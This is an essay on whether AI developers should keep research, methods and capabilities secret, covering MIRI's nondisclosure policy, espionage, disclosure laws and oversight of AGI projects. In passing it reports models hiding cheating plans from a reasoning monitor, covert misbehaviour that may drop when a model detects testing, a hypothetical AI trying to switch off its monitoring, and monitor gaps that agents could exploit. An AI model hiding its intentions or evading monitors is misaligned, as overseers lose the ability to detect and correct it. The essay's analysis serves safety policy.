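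### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to do this, in a field where researchers routinely post their papers online for free.

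Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). MIRI was pursuing what he called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He thought nobody yet understood ideas such as "optimization" well enough to aim a very powerful AI precisely. But understanding such basic ideas better might also help people build more powerful AI, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell in advance whether it would.

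Interval arithmetic gives each number a lower and an upper bound instead of a single approximate value. If the side of a square is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, its area is between 8.41 and 9.61 square metres. The user can see how large the error could be, but the calculation isn't any faster. If MIRI's findings turned out to be like this, they would make AI more reliable without bringing AGI closer, and Soares thought that in that case the institute should spread them as widely as possible.

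Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. But the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and it still shapes how they think about their algorithms. An alignment theory with this kind of influence might start a new line of capability research years after its publication. Soares was much less confident that publishing such a theory would do more good than harm.

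Because it can take years to see where an idea leads, Soares favoured potentially very long delays before publication. He added that the danger is smaller if AGI is near, since a new theory would then have little time to change how people build it. MIRI's researchers disagreed about how near AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. By his argument, the case for withholding basic theory is weaker in 2026 than in 2018 if one of today's companies builds AGI within the next few years.

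His other reasons would apply even if none of the findings were dangerous. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea first and worry about publishing it later. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished work to people who had little use for it. Soares compared MIRI's early results to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which few scientists needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a handful of equations.

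The policy was a response to the unsafe-developer threat, because Soares feared that other AI researchers would read MIRI's work and build on it. His post doesn't mention spies, theft or foreign states, so the policy isn't evidence that MIRI considered espionage the larger danger.

### What the secrecy cost

Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge whom to hire and raise money. It would get less feedback from outsiders and give up the chance to speed up other people's alignment work.

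Commenters on *On MIRI's new research directions*, a link posted by Bensinger (2018), added to this list. One was planning a dissertation on closely related problems and feared repeating work that MIRI had already done in private. Another pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were preparing by reading what it published. A third thought the policy was very bad for building a field of alignment research but sensible for an institute focused on its own results.

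The loss of outside checking is harder to assess. One of Bensinger's readers compared alignment research to a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately and the spacecraft follows the majority. If each team has an independent 10% chance of making a particular mistake, at least two of them will make it only 2.8% of the time. Teams that work apart are less likely to copy one another's mistakes, which favours some privacy. But somebody has to compare the results, which is impossible if the teams never reveal them. The example therefore supports publishing late more than never publishing.

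Publishing doesn't guarantee careful checking either. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI safety researchers have built their own channels for sharing knowledge, partly because peer review is slow and some expect AGI within a few years. A defender of MIRI's policy noted that few outsiders had closely examined its work even when it was public.

Some critics doubted that MIRI's secrets could make much difference. A commenter who had spent much of his career around secrets argued that secrecy slows the spread of information but doesn't stop it. He said it slows information most among friends, who have to negotiate over what they may tell one another. He thought that once an idea reached someone at a large AI developer, it would spread quickly there, while the developer would keep its own improvements hidden. Soares had written that machine learning researchers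 weren't using MIRI's theories. If so, publishing those early theories would have done little harm, but it also wouldn't have made a careless developer much safer.

A later MIRI team had the same worry. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a year in a small group that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. The group kept some ideas private because its members feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread from alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its capability work. Kwa later estimated a 15% chance that this way of thinking would help capabilities. Assuming it would, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the group was careful and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. Together, these estimates imply that the chance of it both helping capabilities and spreading was about 2% if the group was careful and 7.5% if it was not.

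Kwa called all these numbers very rough and concluded that the group should have shared more. Soares replied that he had never been confident any of his ideas would speed up AI, since most ideas don't work. By Kwa's estimates, caution reduced the danger by about five percentage points, but the group also got less feedback on all of its work, including the large part that was probably harmless.

### What became of the policy

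When MIRI announced the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least provide data about the consequences of such a step. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main non-public project had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a way to build AI that would be easier to align than today's models, which learn through gradient descent (many small corrections to a model's weights). Soares didn't know whether the researchers had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

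Ambitious research often fails, so this failure isn't evidence that secrecy was to blame. But outsiders can't find out which of Soares's three explanations is correct, and another group could spend years on the same approach without knowing that MIRI had tried it. An account of what went wrong would help that group, and it would probably be of little use to a careless developer. However, some people at MIRI still had hope for the theory and may have thought it too promising to reveal.

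Most of MIRI's other research was also still private by default in 2020, but it had published some, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on how to reason when every hypothesis being considered might be false. By early 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It therefore needed to explain its views to as many people as possible.

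In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee looked back on the institute's private research. He thought a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". But he called the institute's work on the theory of agents a great success, because its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of the subject. The comparison shows a benefit that private research can't have, but it isn't a fair test of openness, since other people could take up only the ideas they were able to read.

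A donor in the same discussion objected that MIRI had withheld most of its work. The employee answered that fear of speeding up AI was a smaller reason for this than the donor thought, and that MIRI also disliked having to justify each project in detail. MIRI doesn't seem to have formally ended the policy, but it matters less now that research is no longer MIRI's main priority.

### Can researchers separate alignment from capability?

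Training from human feedback is the best-known example of an alignment method that also made AI more useful. People compare pairs of answers, one model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and another learns to give answers that the first scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, with safety as one of their main reasons. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The new models also made up facts less often. Later that year OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose success brought much more money and competition into AI.

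This is close to what Soares had feared, though it happened faster and through a product instead of a new theory. It is less clear whether publishing the method was a mistake. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, which suggests that it mainly made existing abilities easier to use. Other companies also had a strong commercial reason to develop a similar method. If OpenAI had kept its method private, competitors might have released powerful models that were worse at following instructions.

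Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a more disputed case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* looks at Hungry Hungry Hippos, an alternative language model design whose inventors drew on published interpretability findings. It concludes that most good interpretability research should remain unpublished, even though it considers this design unlikely to become standard or to bring AGI much closer. One person who replied thought the example shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction, which seems right given how little effect the case study expects the design to have.

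The study of attention, the mechanism a model uses to determine which earlier words matter, is a stronger example. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, close study of this mechanism has led to numerous fundamental improvements. The article rightly presents this as a success for interpretability, but it is also a reason for caution about publishing.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* sensibly suggested that researchers should hold back a result if they have a specific reason to think it would advance capabilities, but shouldn't treat the whole subject as dangerous. Soares would object that the specific reason may not become apparent for years. That is a serious problem for new theories of intelligence, but less so for a tool that finds a particular fault in a particular model.

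AI companies have continued to publish alignment work that mostly resembles interval arithmetic. In March 2025 OpenAI described using one model to read another's written reasoning during programming tasks, which exposed plans to cheat. When researchers punished the model for writing down such plans, it often kept cheating but hid its intentions. Publishing this result warned other developers about the risk of punishing such plans, a tempting mistake, without telling them how to train a stronger model. Safety and capability still aren't fully separate here, because stopping a model from cheating also makes it a better programming product.

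In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a method that trained models to reason about rules against deception. In their tests, it cut the rate of covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, although some of the improvement may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. The method gave competitors no obvious way to make their models more capable. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document describing the values and character it wants its Claude models to have, and allowed anyone to reuse it. Another developer could adopt the same aims, but would still have to work out much of the training needed to achieve them.

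Developers can partly measure this separation by testing a model's safety and general ability before and after applying a method. If a training method makes a model deceive people less often without changing its scores in mathematics and programming, the method is probably safe to publish. If safety and ability both improve, the developer has to judge whether making everyone else's models safer is worth helping them build AGI. These tests measure only the immediate effect, so they would have missed the later uses of probability theory.

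### Where the two threats give different advice

Whichever threat is more likely, it is usually better to publish a method that makes models more honest and to restrict a finding that would clearly make them more capable. The advice depends most on which threat is more likely when the research is about the weaknesses of safeguards.

A developer might discover that its monitoring misses agents that divide a forbidden task among several accounts. People who mainly fear careless developers will want all other companies to hear about this, because those companies' monitoring may have the same gap, but people who mainly fear spies will want to keep it quiet, because an intruder or a corrupt employee could use the gap to copy model weights unnoticed.

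The developer can mostly satisfy both demands by repairing its own system before publishing the general problem and a way to test for it. It can withhold the exact settings, such as how much activity triggers an alarm. But its competitors also need time to make repairs. In computer security, attackers can learn where to look from even a vague warning, and they often work out the rest within weeks. The developer would therefore have to tell the other companies privately before publishing.

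Some organisations already have rules that allow this kind of limited sharing. Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted a policy of labelling every internal project as secret, private or public, because it expected some of its alignment work to produce insights that could speed up AGI. Soares also wanted to be able to share some findings only with groups he trusted to be careful.

Private sharing works better against careless developers than against spies, because each recipient is another place a spy can steal from. If each company had an independent 10% chance of losing a document to a foreign intelligence service, sharing it among six companies would raise the chance of a loss from 10% to 47%. Companies could reasonably accept that risk to share a weakness that all six can repair within weeks, but not to share the permanent settings of one company's monitor, which the other five don't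 need.

Publishing those settings is risky even if spies aren't a concern. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a future model could learn from a published description exactly what its monitor looks for. It may also come to recognise test questions that appear in its training data. A developer can avoid both problems by publishing how it designs its tests and monitors but showing the actual questions and settings only to outside evaluators.

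## Should developers keep their capabilities and methods secret?

Developers should probably keep their most powerful methods secret, but disclose how capable their systems are and what has gone wrong with them. These methods include model weights, code and algorithmic secrets, which another developer could use to build or run an AGI. Disclosure would cover test results, what a system does inside the company, its accidents and the company's reasons for calling it safe. For example, a company could announce that its new AI does the work of 100 researchers and has twice tried to switch off its monitoring, without explaining how to train such a system.

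In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. People who argue about openness often skip this question, so some seem to disagree when they are talking about different kinds of information.

### What the early critics of openness feared

When OpenAI began in December 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said that anyone would be able to use what it developed. They wanted many people to have powerful AI, so that the well-meaning majority could restrain the few who misused it. Within days, Scott Alexander argued on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that this openness was dangerous.

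Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who ignores safety and wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the principles of AI before he has finished the safety work, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a dangerous system immediately. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances. The threat in this scenario is an unsafe developer, who doesn't need a spy because the research is public.

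The argument assumes that AI would improve too quickly for anyone to react, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff", and that it would be difficult to control. He agreed that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, openness would help to prevent a monopoly.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied that he wanted the public to overwhelmingly support transparency and oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral couldn't build it at home, though he could still run a large company.

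Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, somebody sent Musk a link to it in January 2016 and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, largely accepted the reasoning in an email to Musk, who replied "Yup". Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results.

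In his email, Sutskever worried about a reckless builder and didn't mention theft. He also wrote only about "the science", so he gave no reason to hide how capable a system is or what accidents it has caused.

OpenAI (2024) later quoted the email in response to a lawsuit from Musk, to show that he hadn't expected the company to open-source AGI. Sutskever had also written that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The email shows that OpenAI's founders planned for more secrecy from the beginning, and that their early openness was partly a way to attract staff. We can't tell from the email how much of the later secrecy was for safety, since a company also has a commercial reason to hide a valuable method.

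Bostrom made the argument more precise in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in chips and data, so more of them can compete for the lead. The leader then has less room to slow down for safety, as in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. It might lose its lead if it took six months to finish a safety mechanism, or if it used a safe version of its AI that ran 100 times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom, too, assumed that the danger comes from a careless competitor.

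He also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and several AIs could all act against people.

Bostrom didn't reach one verdict on openness. He gave a different answer for each kind of information:

| What a developer might share | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and code | Fairly harmless while advanced AI is far away, but risky near the end because it makes the race closer |
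| Safety techniques and known risks | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who trust a project have less reason to race against it |

A developer could therefore share its research at first and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that this would lose one of the main benefits of openness. If a company can stop sharing at any time, its openness today doesn't assure anyone that it will share the benefits of AGI.

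Alexander has since become neutral about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he explained that he and other early critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a leading developer. They hadn't known how much it would depend on computing power and training. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but generally can't build a better one. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best downloadable ones, so if the closed models are aligned, they could provide warning and help people prepare. Another reason for his neutrality is that he expects governments to act quickly after the first serious misuse.

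This view is reasonable for today's models, but six months would be a short warning if the next model were an AGI. The view also suggests that a developer should guard its newest algorithms at least as carefully as an older model's weights, because the algorithms can help a competitor build the next model.

### The case for locking up methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made this case in "Lock Down the Labs", part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that protecting weights would become critical once companies had AGI, but that algorithmic secrets already needed much better protection because researchers were then discovering the methods for AGI.

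He estimated that two years of stolen improvements would be worth as much as having about 10 times as many chips, which is close to the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later gave. He pointed out that the United States was willing to cost its own companies hundreds of billions of dollars to keep advanced chips from China, while those companies' employees discussed equally valuable secrets at parties.

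Aschenbrenner argued that espionage is also a safety problem. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave no room. He most feared the theft of an AI that could automate AI research, because China could use it to start improving AI as fast as the United States, and both countries would then rush through the most dangerous period.

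He expected objections that security would slow progress, and answered that it is better to keep 90% of the speed than to have everything stolen. Whether that is right depends on how long the company's lead is. If security slows a company by 10%, after two years it will be about 2.4 months behind where it could have been. If theft would wipe out a 12-month lead, security is worth that delay when it lowers the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. For a six-month lead, it would have to lower the chance by 40 points, and for a two-month lead the slowdown would lose more time than the theft. This calculation counts only time, not what a thief might do with an unsafe system. But it shows that strict secrecy is easiest to justify for a project with a long lead, which no company now has.

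Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and nobody has shown publicly that such a leak happened, but stolen ideas are hard to trace. Much of his evidence was indirect. He listed operations by intelligence agencies, which show the agencies' abilities but not what they have done to AI companies. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading American AI research every night. He also relied on the story that secrecy about graphite doomed the German bomb project, but Park and colleagues have since given good reasons to doubt it.

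Harris and Harris (2025) went further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, writing that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party). The two brothers run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers.

Their most serious evidence comes from unnamed insiders, who told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on all its work. The joke shows that some staff had little confidence in their company's security, but the researcher said "probably" and didn't know whether the spying was happening.

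The public cases they cite are too weak to support their conclusion. Chinese hackers tried to get into OpenAI by sending its employees deceptive emails. An engineer took trade secrets from Google, but a judge has since thrown out his espionage convictions. Hackers backed by the Chinese state stole a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read customers' data, which took skill but didn't involve an AI model. Together these cases make it likely that China has tried to get into AI companies and could succeed, but they don't establish that it has agents in every one. "Penetrated" is also vague, since it could mean one infected laptop or a spy with access to the weights.

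Harris and Harris want the government to be ready to run or closely direct a superintelligence project. The project would have a new data centre with security designed in from the start and would work with intelligence officers who disrupt similar projects abroad. They also want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked. Disrupting rivals would help the project keep its lead, but it would probably also convince them that they were in a fight they had to win.

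Aschenbrenner likewise thinks only a government can stop a determined state. He cites an unnamed security expert who believed China could probably steal AGI weights even after a crash programme by private companies. Aschenbrenner recommends sealed offices, intense vetting, constant monitoring and the threat of prison for anyone who leaks. These rules are meant to protect methods, but they would also make it much harder for staff to warn outsiders that a system was dangerous.

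One detail in the Gladstone investigation supports more disclosure. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. American agencies can't freely spy on American companies, but China can, so Chinese officials may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than American officials do. If so, the companies' secrecy mainly keeps their own government uninformed.

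### The case against building AGI in secret

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) starts from the same observation, that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from Stalin. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, used to oppose openness because he thought it would produce a race that someone would win by cutting corners. He changed his mind because he came to believe the race was happening anyway.

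Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to wait longer once they have AGI, while they use it to automate their research, because they would fear public anger, competitors and government intervention. He also expects them to tell the president early. If someone later revealed the project's dangers, the president would then be more likely to see that person as a traitor than as a whistleblower.

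Inside such a project, only a few dozen people would check whether the AI was aligned. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would have strong incentives to believe that they hadn't taken a terrible risk. The worst mistakes would be those that the AI itself tried to stop anyone from noticing and correcting. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its owners believe is aligned.

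If he is wrong and the system does obey, the same few people could use it to take power. Even fairly decent leaders might be tempted. For example, they might fear being prosecuted for their earlier recklessness if they gave up control, and ask the AI how to avoid that.

A hidden flaw in an AGI is more likely to be found if more people look for it. Suppose that each of 30 insiders has an independent 1% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. If 1,000 outsiders also look, and each has only a 0.3% chance, at least one outsider will find it 95% of the time. These figures are too high, because people with similar training miss similar things. Outsiders would also raise many false alarms, and somebody would have to recognise the real one and act on it. But the outsiders would still help a great deal if they were even partly independent.

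Under Kokotajlo's remedy, companies would keep the weights secret but publish their internal systems' scores on the most important tests. They would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those systems under close monitoring. They would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more people first.

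Situational Awareness and Kokotajlo's essay both recommend protecting the weights, and Kokotajlo doesn't ask anyone to publish training methods. The remaining disagreement is about how much a rival would learn from what he does want to publish. He thinks China would discover most of it by spying anyway. His argument is more convincing if Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every laboratory, because China would then learn little from disclosure while everyone else would learn a lot.

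One person who replied to Kokotajlo objected that American companies probably don't spy on one another as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. An announcement could therefore help rival American companies even if China learned nothing new from it. It might show them which research was worth copying and persuade investors to fund it. Outside access to the model would also make distillation easier. Another person replied that people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, and that official disclosure would matter more to the public, who can otherwise dismiss the rumours as hype.

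Announcements can help competitors. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning but reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. DeepSeek may have been pursuing the idea already, and US agencies say that it also distilled American models. Still, OpenAI had shown that the approach was worth the money, much as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible.

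A company can reduce this problem by reporting what its system can do without saying which training change made it possible. If an AI can break into most corporate networks, the public needs to know that, but not how much reinforcement learning it took.

### Does secrecy damage the project itself?

The claim that openness makes a country stronger is much older than today's AI companies. Kantrowitz (1989) defined openness as public access to the information needed for making public decisions, and admitted that this also informs adversaries. He used the term "weapon of openness" to mean what openness contributes to a society's survival after subtracting what its enemies gain.

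Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at Dartmouth College, distinguished ordinary errors from "cherished" ones, which powerful people want to protect. Critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals when science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, and the side with more influence may win even if it is wrong. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, so he expected secret organisations to get worse over time.

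Kantrowitz used the National Security Agency as evidence. A former director, Bobby Inman, had objected to open research on cryptography because a handful of mathematicians might reveal weaknesses to other countries. Kantrowitz replied that Inman must therefore have believed that a few people working openly would find things that even the best secret programmes in those countries would miss. If so, the NSA's own secret programme might miss things too.

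He accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. The people who built the atomic bomb had learned their habits in open science, and the war gave them a reason to behave well. He thought the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and corrupt system of secrecy.

Critics of this argument point out that he gave few examples. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline. The NSA probably also knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies routinely develop products in secret, and many do very well.

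The example of private companies is less reassuring for AGI. Customers will soon correct a company that overrates its product, but a company that overrates its safety may not find out until there is a disaster. Bostrom similarly thought it easier to fool oneself about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because capabilities get more objective feedback. So a secret project might make rapid progress and still cling to a mistaken belief about alignment. This could happen within months, so the argument doesn't depend on Kantrowitz's more doubtful claim that secret organisations decay over decades.

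### Could a government project be secure and still face scrutiny?

A government could protect an AGI project better than a company can, but it could also hide the project's failures more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to reduce the dangers if the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her main proposals can all work without publishing weights or algorithms:

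- A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each major stage of training and internal use. Congress would make its decisions binding.
- Before each stage, the technical teams would have to present a convincing safety case. If they couldn't, the project would stop there.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, with more senior people deciding whether to extend the pause.
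- Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it.
- A special inspector general would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each stage.

This would be a big improvement on the project that Kokotajlo describes, because some of the people checking the AI would have no duty to finish it quickly. But it would probably add dozens of reviewers, and Kokotajlo wants thousands. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people understand both AI and auditing, and a government that feared spies would be reluctant to hire outsiders anyway.

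The emergency stop shows how security and safety can conflict. If any technician can halt training, so can a spy who wants to delay the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of this but would require senior approval for pauses longer than about an hour. That seems reasonable, since a false alarm would delay training by only about an hour, while missing a real danger might cause irreversible harm.

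The board's independence is more doubtful. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its members, up to five, with Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, so she wants the new board to have binding powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025. A board that blocked a president's most important project would need stronger protection against dismissal.

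She also admits that perhaps nobody will know how to write an adequate safety case for very advanced models by the time the project can train them. Her rules would then require the project to pause. A government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to change the rules instead.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, compares a US national project with the present approach, in which the government regulates companies lightly. The team rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. It rates a national project better on misuse, because fewer people would get the most powerful systems, but worse on the risks of war and a lasting authoritarian regime. The team wants an international halt to AI development, so it has little reason to rate either option generously. Even so, the ratings are a useful warning that stronger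 security wouldn't by itself make a project's AI easier to control.

A national project could combine the two aims better if Congress classified its weights and algorithms but required it to publish test results and accidents on a fixed schedule. The rules for the Defense Department's inspector general are a partial precedent. They require a report to Congress twice a year and its release to the public within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security. For an AGI project, that exception would have to be narrow, or officials could use it to hide any embarrassing failure.

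### What developers disclose in 2026

The leading American developers now publish much less about their methods than they did when OpenAI began. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. The leading companies still keep the weights of their best models private. They do publish safety test results when they release a model, and Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its systems.

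Chinese developers are often more open about their methods than American ones, and they produce the best downloadable models. Astral Codex Ten reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter in 2026 supporting open weights. The letter didn't oblige OpenAI to release its own best models. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supports open weights for models without dangerous capabilities. American secrecy still protects the newest methods, but a careless developer anywhere can start from a downloadable model only about six months behind the best.

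Developers are less consistent about disclosing achievements and failures. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, it explained why, which warned other organisations about the model's hacking skills without giving them the model. Bad news has tended to come out more slowly. The public learned about the July attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and about OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches about three months after they began.

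Laws now require some disclosure, mostly about safety and not about methods:

| Law | What the public sees | What officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the risks of using models internally |
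| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 | A summary of the data used in training | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents involving the most capable models |

California law lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish and protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so it already separates methods from achievements to some extent. Its weakness is that the public learns about a model mainly when the company releases it. Kokotajlo worries most about a developer secretly keeping an AGI for its own research. That developer would have to send California summaries of its risk assessments, but it wouldn't have to tell the public what the system could do.

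The public also learns little about espionage from these laws. California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its weights to a foreign state without having to report it under that rule. The EU's approach is stricter. Companies that have signed the code of practice accompanying its AI Act should report a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, but the office doesn't have to tell the public.
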